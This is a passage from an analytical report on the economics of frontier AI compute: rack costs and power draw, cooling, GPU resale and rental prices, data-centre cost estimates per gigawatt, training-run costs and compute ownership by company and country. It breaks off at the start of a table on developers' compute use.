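Part counts rise roughly in line with rack prices. The GB300 rack costs about $6.70 per component, and the VR200 costs $6.00 per component if it has 1.3 million components. But the cost of individual components varies enormously. In Bernstein's estimate, the 72 GPUs, their HBM, the CPU memory and the storage make up nearly four-fifths of the rack's cost. Bernstein's estimate is $1.3 million higher than Morgan Stanley's for the same number of parts, solely because of higher memory costs.

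### Weight and transport

Nvidia gave the GB200 rack's weight as 3,000 pounds, or 1.36 tonnes. Huang later said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, which is too high unless he included packaging. His figure fits the next generation better, as TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* gives a weight close to two tons for a Vera Rubin rack.

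Both racks are ordinary freight. A lorry with a 20-tonne payload could take 14 GB200 racks, which together hold about 1,000 GPUs. In May 2025 the largest cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 such racks a week, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). At 600,000 parts per rack, that is nearly 600 million parts a week for each company. The factory assembles the parts before shipping, so their number makes little difference to the carrier.

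Particle News reports that the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack are on 18 removable trays, which works out to four per tray. Someone can therefore move a few chips without moving the whole two-ton rack.

### Rated and measured power

Rated power is the maximum the maker tells customers to plan for. The owner has to size cables, transformers and cooling for it, but the machine usually draws less. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, measured the difference on eight-H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts.

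The data combine two sets of measurements, with 116,646 readings from nine training runs. Brookhaven National Laboratory took readings from one server every five minutes while it trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter language model. A cloud company had published the other set as part of an industry benchmark, with readings taken about every two seconds on groups of up to 64 servers.

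| Condition | Power per server | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.8 kW | 18% |
| Image classifier with small batches | 4.6 kW average | 45% |
| GPT-3 on 64 servers | 7.67 kW average | 75% |
| 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.79 kW average, the highest | 76% |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs | 8.4 kW | 82% |
| Highest single reading | 8.76 kW | 86% |

No run came close to the rating, and neither did a test designed to push the GPUs and CPUs as hard as possible. One reason is that a rating has to allow for every part reaching its maximum at once. Another is that GPUs often wait for data. In the run that averaged 4.6 kilowatts, the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time.

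Counting only the GPUs underestimates a server's power use because it leaves out the CPUs, memory, fans and network cards. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists the H100 at 700 watts, so eight have a combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts. When Newkirk and colleagues used the GPU and server ratings to estimate the energy of the training runs, the estimates were off by an average of 27% and 37%, respectively.

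Their own formula had an average error of about 11%. It is

$$\hat{Y} = P_{\text{idle}} + \beta\,\frac{\log x}{\alpha + \log x}$$

where $x$ is the number of operations each server performs in one training step, $P_{\text{idle}}$ is 1.86 kilowatts, $\alpha$ is 5.11 and $\beta$ is 6.89 kilowatts for language models. Power climbs quickly as a server gets more work and then levels off. With base-10 logarithms the formula gives 7.2 kilowatts for the GPT-3 run, about 7% below the measured value.

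The largest run used 512 GPUs and lasted less than an hour, so it was tiny compared with a frontier run. The Brookhaven server was also air-cooled. The 76% figure is therefore good evidence about H100 servers but weak evidence about Blackwell or Rubin racks.

Nvidia's planning figures for Rubin also suggest that racks draw less than their rated power. Fitting 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts allows 180 kilowatts for each rack of 72, or 82% of Bernstein's 220-kilowatt rating. If the 100 megawatts covers the whole site, including cooling, the rack itself gets even less. Dividing a site's power by a rack's rating will therefore probably undercount the chips at the site.

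Some of the unused margin is useful because power draw fluctuates during training. GPUs working on the same model pause together whenever they exchange results. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the power draw of an 80,000-GPU cluster could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds.

### Why dense racks need liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. The heat that air or water can carry away is

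$$P = \rho c \dot{V}\,\Delta T$$

where $\rho c$ is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of it by one degree, $\dot{V}$ the volume that flows past each second and $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature. If air warms by 15°C on its way through, a 10.2-kilowatt H100 server needs a little over half a cubic metre per second, which strong fans can manage. A 120-kilowatt rack needs nearly 7 cubic metres per second and a 220-kilowatt rack about 12. The front of a rack measures little more than a square metre, so air would have to blow through the larger one at around 10 metres per second. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat by volume, and 3.5 litres per second would do the same job.

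Individual chips also give off more heat than they used to. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists 300–350 watts for the V100 and 400 for the A100, the two generations before the H100. A TrendForce report carried by TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Hopper* puts the B200 above 1,000 watts. In a liquid-cooled rack, water runs through a metal plate that sits directly on the chip.

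Spreading the GPUs over more racks would make cooling easier but would lengthen the links between them, and fast electrical signals fade within a short distance in copper. The 5,000 cables that Tom's Hardware describes have a combined length of just over two miles, so the average cable is about 65 centimetres long. Optical links reach further but cost more and use more power.

Huang said in his March keynote that the Vera Rubin system is cooled with water at 45°C (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so a site can usually get rid of the heat without refrigeration. Liquid cooling replaces fans, but it doesn't always reduce a server's own power consumption. Newkirk and colleagues point out that cooler chips can run faster and may then draw more power.

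Cooling is a bigger constraint on using a rack than weight is on moving it. An ordinary server room has neither the cooling water nor the 120 to 220 kilowatts of power that a single rack needs.

### Second-hand prices

Used accelerators lose most of their value, but not right away. Cao and colleagues collected prices from eBay listings up to March 2026. An A100 with 40 GB of memory had fallen from $12,000 at its launch in May 2020 to $1,900, a loss of 84%. A V100 with 16 GB, launched two years earlier at $10,000, was down to $60.

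They describe the decline with the curve

$$P(t) = P_0\,e^{-(t/\tau)^{\beta}}$$

where $P_0$ is the launch price and $t$ the age in months. The fitted values are $\tau = 48.3$ and $\beta = 2.43$ for the V100, and $\tau = 61.7$ and $\beta = 4.66$ for the A100. Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the percentage lost each month grows with age. At five years, the curves leave the V100 with 18% of its launch price and the A100 with 42%. The A100 has held its value better, though it is now losing it quickly.

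The curves match the prices almost perfectly, which usually means they were fitted to only a few prices. None of those prices come from a chip's first three or four years, when the original owner is still using it. Large companies may also resell in bulk on quite different terms.

About four years after its launch, the H100 was selling second-hand for $18,500, nearly 60% of the roughly $32,000 that Cao and colleagues give as its 2024 list price. It held its value better than Huang suggested in March 2025, when he said that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (Lockwood, 2025, *GTC 2025 recap*).

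Very old chips can still do useful work. Cao and colleagues built a machine from 128 used V100s and other second-hand parts and ran trained language models on it for a year. Building it would cost $22,000 at March 2026 prices. Its GPUs have 2,048 GB of memory in total, more than the 1,536 GB in a $600,000 B200 server.

The used V100s are less of a bargain than they look, because the study compares the price of their GPUs alone with the price of a whole B200 server. On that basis, the V100s produce 0.20 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each dollar when they run a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.06 for the B200 server. The V100 figure falls to about 0.07 when the price is $22,000 for the full machine instead of $7,680 for the GPUs. The B200 server also produces more than 20 times as much text in total, and its GPUs are rated at upwards of 8 kilowatts, compared with 38 or more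 for the V100s. Cao and colleagues calculate that on average grid electricity the used machine causes over 40 times the carbon emissions per token with the larger model.

The tests covered only running finished models. Training requires far more communication between chips, which is where old hardware is weakest, so a newcomer can't build a frontier training cluster cheaply by buying V100s.

### Rental prices and useful life

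Rents have moved differently from resale prices. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang said the cloud price of Ampere, the A100's generation, was rising about six years after it first shipped. He credited Nvidia's software, which keeps old GPUs useful for many kinds of work. Scarcity is at least as good an explanation, since customers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones. Huang also has an interest in the claim, because buyers will pay more for a chip if they expect it to earn money for longer.

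Falling resale prices don't contradict him. A cloud customer rents a working A100 with power, cooling and a network already in place, while someone who buys one on eBay has to provide all three. If sites and electricity are scarce, installed chips can become more valuable even as resale prices fall.

Running an old chip costs little. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the high electricity price in Bernstein's analysis, an A100 drawing its full 400 watts uses six cents of electricity an hour. Even if the server and cooling double or triple that cost, the owner gains by renting the chip out for anything above about 20 cents an hour. Bernstein assumes accounting lives of four to six years for servers and network equipment, so an A100 that still earns rent after six years has outlasted its accounting life.

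The main drawback of keeping an old chip may be that it uses power a newer one could use. Bernstein reportedly expects operators to keep GPUs running as long as they can and put the latest generation in new buildings. If they can't get more power or space, they may have to remove working GPUs to make room.

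## Site records and training-run estimates: what a frontier cluster costs

Racks account for about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI site. The rest goes to land, buildings, cooling and enough electrical equipment to supply a city. Owners rarely publish an itemised bill, so analysts estimate the site's power capacity from external measurements and multiply it by a cost per watt.

### How outsiders measure a site

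Epoch AI looks for the cooling equipment. Since the electricity ends up as heat, the capacity of the coolers is close to the power capacity of the computers. Most modern sites have their coolers on the roof or around the buildings, where satellite images show them as rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. The estimate is then

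$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,q}{h}$$

where $n$ is the number of cooling units, $q$ the capacity of each and $h$ an allowance for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. The result, called IT power, covers only the computing hardware. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies it by 1.2 for a hyperscaler's site and by 1.4 for most others.

At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

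A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity can help estimate the site's power, since owners often install enough to run it at full load, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Epoch AI also points out that a permit describes a site at one point in time, so the site may already be larger than its latest permit suggests.

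Companies sometimes publish the figures themselves. The developer Crusoe published the power capacity and GPU count of Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and uses 147.

The method can fail badly when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Epoch AI estimates its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

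Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. A Blackwell rack draws 120 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, or 1.67 kilowatts each. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14%, for a total of 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. If Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power all went to Blackwell racks, the site would have about 434,000 GPUs. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the site would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives 1.0 million for November 2026.

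### Bernstein's sum for one gigawatt

The most detailed recent estimate of a site's cost is Bernstein's, from June 2026. It assumes a site full of Vera Rubin racks, each rated at 220 kilowatts, that together use about 78% of the site's electricity. One gigawatt then supports about 3,557 racks, or 256,000 GPUs.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million | $32.3 billion |
| Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $15.0 billion |
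| Total | $47.3 billion |

The total works out at $185,000 per GPU, more than three times the $55,000 that Bernstein assumes for the GPU itself.

The number of racks per gigawatt is a large source of uncertainty. Nvidia's plan fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts, because racks seldom draw their full rated power. At that density, a one-gigawatt site would hold 400,000 GPUs. At Bernstein's prices, the racks would cost $50.6 billion and the whole site about $66 billion. The site would also do more computing, and the cost per GPU would fall to $164,000.

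Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site using Blackwell, the previous generation of chips, costs $40.5 billion. The Rubin site costs 17% more and does 2.1 times as much arithmetic per second, so each dollar buys nearly 80% more computing. Part of the gain comes from the fact that the same $15 billion of land, buildings and equipment now supports twice the computing.

### Why estimates per gigawatt disagree

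Epoch AI's cost model gives a much lower figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. That figure is per gigawatt of IT power, while Bernstein's is per gigawatt of power for the whole facility. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI's figure is about $30 billion, which widens the gap between the two estimates.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses a third unit, giving $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out the 14% for other computing equipment. Dividing by 1.14 to include that equipment's power gives $38.6 billion, so Epoch AI seems to have changed its unit more than its estimate. Bernstein's $47.3 billion converts to about $60 billion per gigawatt of rack power, 37% more than Epoch AI's $44 billion.

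The choice of hardware explains much of that 37%. Epoch AI uses one cost per watt for every site because AI chips' price per watt has hardly changed. Vera Rubin seems to be an exception. At Bernstein's price, the rack costs $41 per rated watt, compared with $33 for a GB300 rack at $4 million. More expensive memory accounts for a good part of the increase.

Older estimates fit this explanation. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein put a gigawatt of Blackwell at about $35 billion, or $5.9 million per rack, of which $2.5 million was for physical infrastructure. Nvidia had estimated $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein suggested that Nvidia was looking ahead to later chips, and Bernstein's later estimate for Rubin is close to the bottom of Nvidia's range.

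Van Berkel's range of $35–60 billion covers nearly all these estimates, but his breakdown is hard to believe. He puts computing hardware at only $12–20 billion for a site with 8,000 racks, or $1.5–2.5 million per rack, which is less than any other estimate for a Blackwell rack. Epoch AI's estimate that hardware makes up two-thirds of the cost is more plausible, and Bernstein's figures give 68%.

None of these estimates seems to include a power plant. A site that can't get enough electricity from the grid has to generate its own. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that could run a one-gigawatt site, which would add about 7% to Bernstein's total.

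### The largest sites now

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites with more than 800 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. Each cost in the table is the site's power multiplied by Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | IT power now | Cost | Planned IT power | Cost when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | $39 billion | 1,925 MW in 2028 | $73 billion |
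| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 946 MW | $36 billion | 1,531 MW in 2027 | $58 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | $31 billion | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 | $86 billion |

The cost estimates for completed sites are probably too low, since their owners will fill much of the new space with Rubin or later hardware. At Bernstein's higher cost per watt, Fairwater would cost about $118 billion. In November 2025, Epoch AI itself forecast a cost of more than $100 billion.

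Plans also slip. Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be fully running by September 2027 and now expects the second quarter of 2028. It expected Colossus 2 to reach one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, but the site had only about 560,000 H100-equivalents in April, well under half the 1.5 million it has now.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* ranks Colossus 2 first in computing capacity, although New Carlisle has the most electrical power. The two rankings differ because chips vary in how much arithmetic they do per watt.

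A site may also contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network links them. The owner may divide the machines among several customers. The $36 billion for Colossus 2 is therefore an upper limit on the cost of any cluster inside it.

### Yearly costs: wear outweighs electricity

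Bernstein spreads the whole $47.3 billion over six years, so the yearly charge for equipment losing its value (depreciation) is about $7.9 billion. Electricity costs much less. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs $1.3 billion at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

Even that is probably too high, because Bernstein uses a high electricity rate and assumes full power all year. Epoch AI models a site with a gigawatt of IT power that runs at 71% of capacity and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to its electricity use, bringing the yearly bill to about $0.6 billion.

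Cheap electricity therefore saves an owner less than cheap hardware does. Halving Bernstein's electricity price would save about $660 million a year, about as much as a 12% discount on the racks would save in depreciation.

Depreciation leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. Epoch AI includes it with a standard formula for repaying a sum in equal yearly amounts:

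$$A = K\,\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

where $K$ is the purchase cost, $r$ the yearly rate of return and $n$ the number of years. The fraction comes to 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings and their equipment. Applied to Epoch AI's $26 billion and $12 billion, these rates give $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year. With electricity, the sum is about $8.4 billion, nearly all of Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion. The same rates applied to Bernstein's site give $9.7 billion before electricity, compared with $7.9 billion of plain depreciation.

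### How long the hardware lasts

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years, on the grounds that data-centre GPUs often last no longer. Bernstein gives accounting lives of four to six years.

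The table recalculates the cost of Bernstein's site using different assumed lifespans. Buildings and electrical equipment last much longer than racks, so the last three rows spread their $15 billion cost over an assumed 20 years.

| Life of the racks | Life of the rest | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 years | $7.9 billion |
| 4 years | 4 years | $11.8 billion |
| 6 years | 20 years | $6.1 billion |
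| 4 years | 20 years | $8.8 billion |
| 3 years | 20 years | $11.5 billion |

The argument for a short chip life is that new chips quickly reduce the value of old ones. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar buys nearly five times as much performance after four years, so a four-year-old chip should be worth about a fifth of its original price if buyers can get all the new chips they want.

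Resale and rental prices support assuming a longer useful life for AI chips. A used H100 still sold for nearly 60% of its list price about four years after launch, and rents for the older A100 were rising. A chip's useful life seems to depend less on physical wear than on the supply of new chips.

By Bernstein's figures, an owner also seems better off keeping old racks if it can build elsewhere. Suppose a company has a gigawatt of Blackwell racks and wants more computing. Replacing them with Rubin racks costs $32.3 billion, but the company loses the computing it already had. A new Rubin site costs $47.3 billion and lets the company keep the Blackwell racks running. Before any resale, replacement costs about 30% more per unit of added computing. It is cheaper only if the company can sell the old racks for more than about $7.5 billion.

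A longer accounting life can make a company look more profitable without saving it any cash. Moving Bernstein's racks from four years to six cuts the yearly expense by $2.7 billion, but the company has still paid $32.3 billion for them. If the racks become obsolete after four years, it has to write off the remaining third of their cost at once. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, call data-centre depreciation the most critical cost for cloud companies. They warn that short replacement cycles and uncertain demand for AI could create wider economic risks in the medium term.

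The dispute won't be settled until the current chips are older. The evidence for long lives comes from a period of shortage, and Blackwell hasn't yet been in service for three years.

### From training compute to number of chips

A training run's size gives another way to estimate the cost of a cluster. The number of chips is

$$N = \frac{C}{F\,u\,t}$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations in the run, $F$ the number a chip can do per second, $u$ the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation) and $t$ the length of the run in seconds.

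A 100-day training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 H100s, which cost $4.3 billion at $30,000 each. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it does 4×10¹⁴ per second, or about 3.5×10²¹ over the 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and machines fail during a long run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40%, while Van Berkel reports 40–70% for frontier models. At 70%, the same run needs only 83,000 chips.

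The developer can also reduce the number of chips it needs by training for longer or using less precise numbers. Doubling the run to 200 days halves the number of chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout also halves it, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer with little money can choose a longer run, but only up to a point, because competitors may release better models before it ends.

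The $4.3 billion covers only the GPUs. Complete H100 servers would bring the total to $5.1 billion, at the $35,000 per GPU implied by an indictment. The servers are rated at 184 megawatts, or 210 with other computing equipment. A complete 210-megawatt site costs about $8 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

Companies with frontier models own far more chips than one training run requires. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the computing speed needed for the largest training runs. Developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than 25% of the computing that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai used for research and development. A company with exactly 145,000 H100s could complete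 the run, but it would have no chips left for the experiments it needs to design the model.

### What one run costs

The amortised cost of the same run is much lower. If the $4.3 billion of GPUs lasts four years, 100 days use up about $300 million of it. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year also includes the building, electricity and a return on capital. At that rate, 210 megawatts for 100 days costs about $490 million, roughly one-sixteenth of the cost of owning the site.

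*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, the 2024 study behind the earlier figures for GPT-4, uses a similar method. It estimates what the developer paid for the chips, servers and network, then calculates the cost of the training run as the value that hardware lost during the run plus the cost of energy.

Developers seldom publish the cost of models newer than GPT-4, but growth rates allow a rough estimate. The 2024 study found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives 3.5-fold. Applied to GPT-4's $40 million in early 2023, the lower rate gives about $860 million for a frontier run in late 2026, and the higher rate gives $3.2 billion. The range is wide because the difference in growth rates compounds over three and a half years.

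The size of the largest sites narrows the range of likely costs somewhat. Using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would cost about $2.2 billion at Epoch AI's yearly rate. In that time, at 40% utilisation, it could do about 5×10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 10²⁸ in 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is ten times the total for the H100 run. If developers still set aside only a fraction of their machines for the final run, most runs in late 2026 probably cost well under $2 billion. A longer run, or one that combines several sites, could cost more.

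### What DeepSeek's figure leaves out

The best-known low figure comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

A rental price includes the owner's hardware costs, building, electricity and profit, but only for the hours of the run. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each, eleven times the published figure.

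The figure also leaves out staff, data and earlier experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at the three companies that Epoch AI examined. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its research computing would have cost more than $22 million at the same rental price.

Still, the figure is low mainly because the run was small. The 5×10²⁶ FLOP run takes 347 million GPU-hours, about 125 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. At $2 an hour, it would cost nearly $700 million, compared with the $490 million estimate for an owner. The difference could cover the rental company's profit and idle time.

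### Why bills rise while chips improve

AI developers have increased the size of their training runs much faster than chips have become cheaper to use. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*. If each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, training costs should grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI's own figure is 3.5-fold.

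A training run of fixed size becomes cheaper over time. By this measure, the hardware cost of a GPT-4-sized run would have fallen by three-quarters between early 2023 and late 2026. Developers have spent these savings, and much more, on larger runs.

Epoch AI calculated the 49% by adding up the rated performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and dividing it by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. The 90% confidence range is 36–66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell replaced Hopper. The measure covers chips or modules, but not the servers, memory and storage that make the Vera Rubin rack so expensive, so performance per dollar may improve more slowly for complete racks.

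*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measures whole machines instead. It covers those that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold |

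More chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth in performance. Dividing performance growth by cost growth shows that performance per dollar improved about 32% a year, less than the 49% for chips since 2023. The study covers an earlier period and includes servers and networks. Its individual cost estimates are also rough. By its own assessment, 90% of them should be within a factor of three of the true cost.

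Longer training runs account for the rest of the difference between growth in machine speed and growth in training compute. Measured in whichever number format is fastest, the largest company-owned machines became about 3.0 times as fast each year, and training runs became 1.4 times as long. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth in training compute that an earlier study found for 2018 to 2024. Developers can't keep lengthening their runs at this rate, because after four years a 100-day run would last more than a year. Once they stop, they will need to enlarge their clusters faster to maintain the same growth in compute, so their hardware bills will also rise faster.

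The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the cost of the leading machine grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about $20 billion in November 2026. The hardware in Colossus 2 would cost about $25 billion at Epoch AI's cost per watt, so spending has at least kept up with that trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every year in the older data.

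If the older trends continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identifies power as the most likely obstacle. The implied cost of $100,000 per chip no longer looks extreme, because Bernstein already puts a Vera Rubin rack at $126,000 per GPU.

### How much of the bill is Nvidia's profit

Nvidia's profit on GPUs makes up about a fifth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, based on Bernstein's figures. The site has 256,000 GPUs at $55,000 each, or $14.1 billion in all. Nvidia's operating margin is 67%, so removing its profit from the GPUs would save about $9.4 billion and lower the site's cost from $47.3 billion to about $38 billion.

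A fifth is a lower bound, because Nvidia sells much of the rack besides the GPUs. Bernstein lists the high-bandwidth memory, CPUs and networking separately, at a total of $2.54 million per rack. Nvidia designs the CPUs and many of the networking parts, and customers can only buy the memory as part of the GPU. If Nvidia earns the same 67% margin on all of these, its profit rises by $6 billion to about $15.5 billion, a third of the site's cost. Nvidia probably also earns more than its average margin on the GPUs.

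If Nvidia earned 67% on everything in the racks, its profit would be $21.6 billion, or 46% of the total. This upper limit is almost certainly too high, because other companies make the storage and much of the cooling and power equipment, and server makers take a share for assembly.

A cluster owner can save on accelerators by avoiding Nvidia, as Google does with its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. The estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and Nvidia's selling price for the GB300, so the GB300 figure includes most of Nvidia's profit. Google still has to pay for the network, building and power supply around the chip.

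Even at the upper limit, a gigawatt of capacity would cost nearly $26 billion without Nvidia's profit. That profit therefore doesn't explain why so few companies can afford one site, though it may determine whether a company can afford three sites instead of two.

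## Ownership counts: who holds frontier compute

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This fits the claim that cost concentrates frontier compute in a few firms, but it doesn't show that cost is the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, are not on the list of owners because they rent nearly all their chips.

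### The largest owners

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold accelerators with a combined capacity of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about five million of these and Meta 2.3 million, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 35% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of Google's capacity to its own TPUs. Excluding those TPUs, the five companies owned about 64% of the remaining capacity.

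Companies rarely say how many accelerators they own, so Epoch AI estimates who bought Nvidia's. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each customer buys, and Epoch AI adjusts their figures to agree with Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capital spending. It attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

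Meta's purchasing plans offer a rough check on the analysts' figures. In January 2024 Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, or 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Hopper sales. The analysts' figures imply 11%. Meta hasn't confirmed that it bought all 340,000.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes several gaps in the data. A significant minority of the chips belong to "Other" owners that Epoch AI can't fully identify. The count leaves out smuggled chips and doesn't show where any chip is. It also defines ownership loosely, such as by attributing data centres to xAI that outside investors partly own. Epoch AI has also revised its estimates. It earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024, so the revision changed the level by a few points but still shows an upward trend.

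The shares also depend on the unit. An H100-equivalent measures peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI has a second index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's capacity by peak speed and about 73% by the second index. Google's newest TPU had about 14% by the second index, and all other chips, including Google's older TPUs, had the remaining 13%. Google's lead would therefore probably be smaller by the second index. But the index is a modeled estimate, and in a test with one large language model, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

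### Countries and sectors

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the US share at 75% and China's at 15%, based on machines known by early 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead and finds that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that customs records are useful here because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

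These two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the American share makes that figure more credible. The supercomputer study covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity and depends on what owners make public. Customs records cover far more chips but can miss those later moved without being declared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3% of the world total. China's share may therefore be a few points higher than customs records indicate.

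The American share has grown recently. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's data, the United States received 60–63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period, but its chips were slower on average.

Companies have also overtaken governments and universities, and their share of the capacity covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which was more than 50 times as fast. The true company share may be above 80%, because Google discloses little about its TPUs and the study is missing most of them.

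### Owning, renting and controlling

The developers of frontier models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of the largest developers used in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
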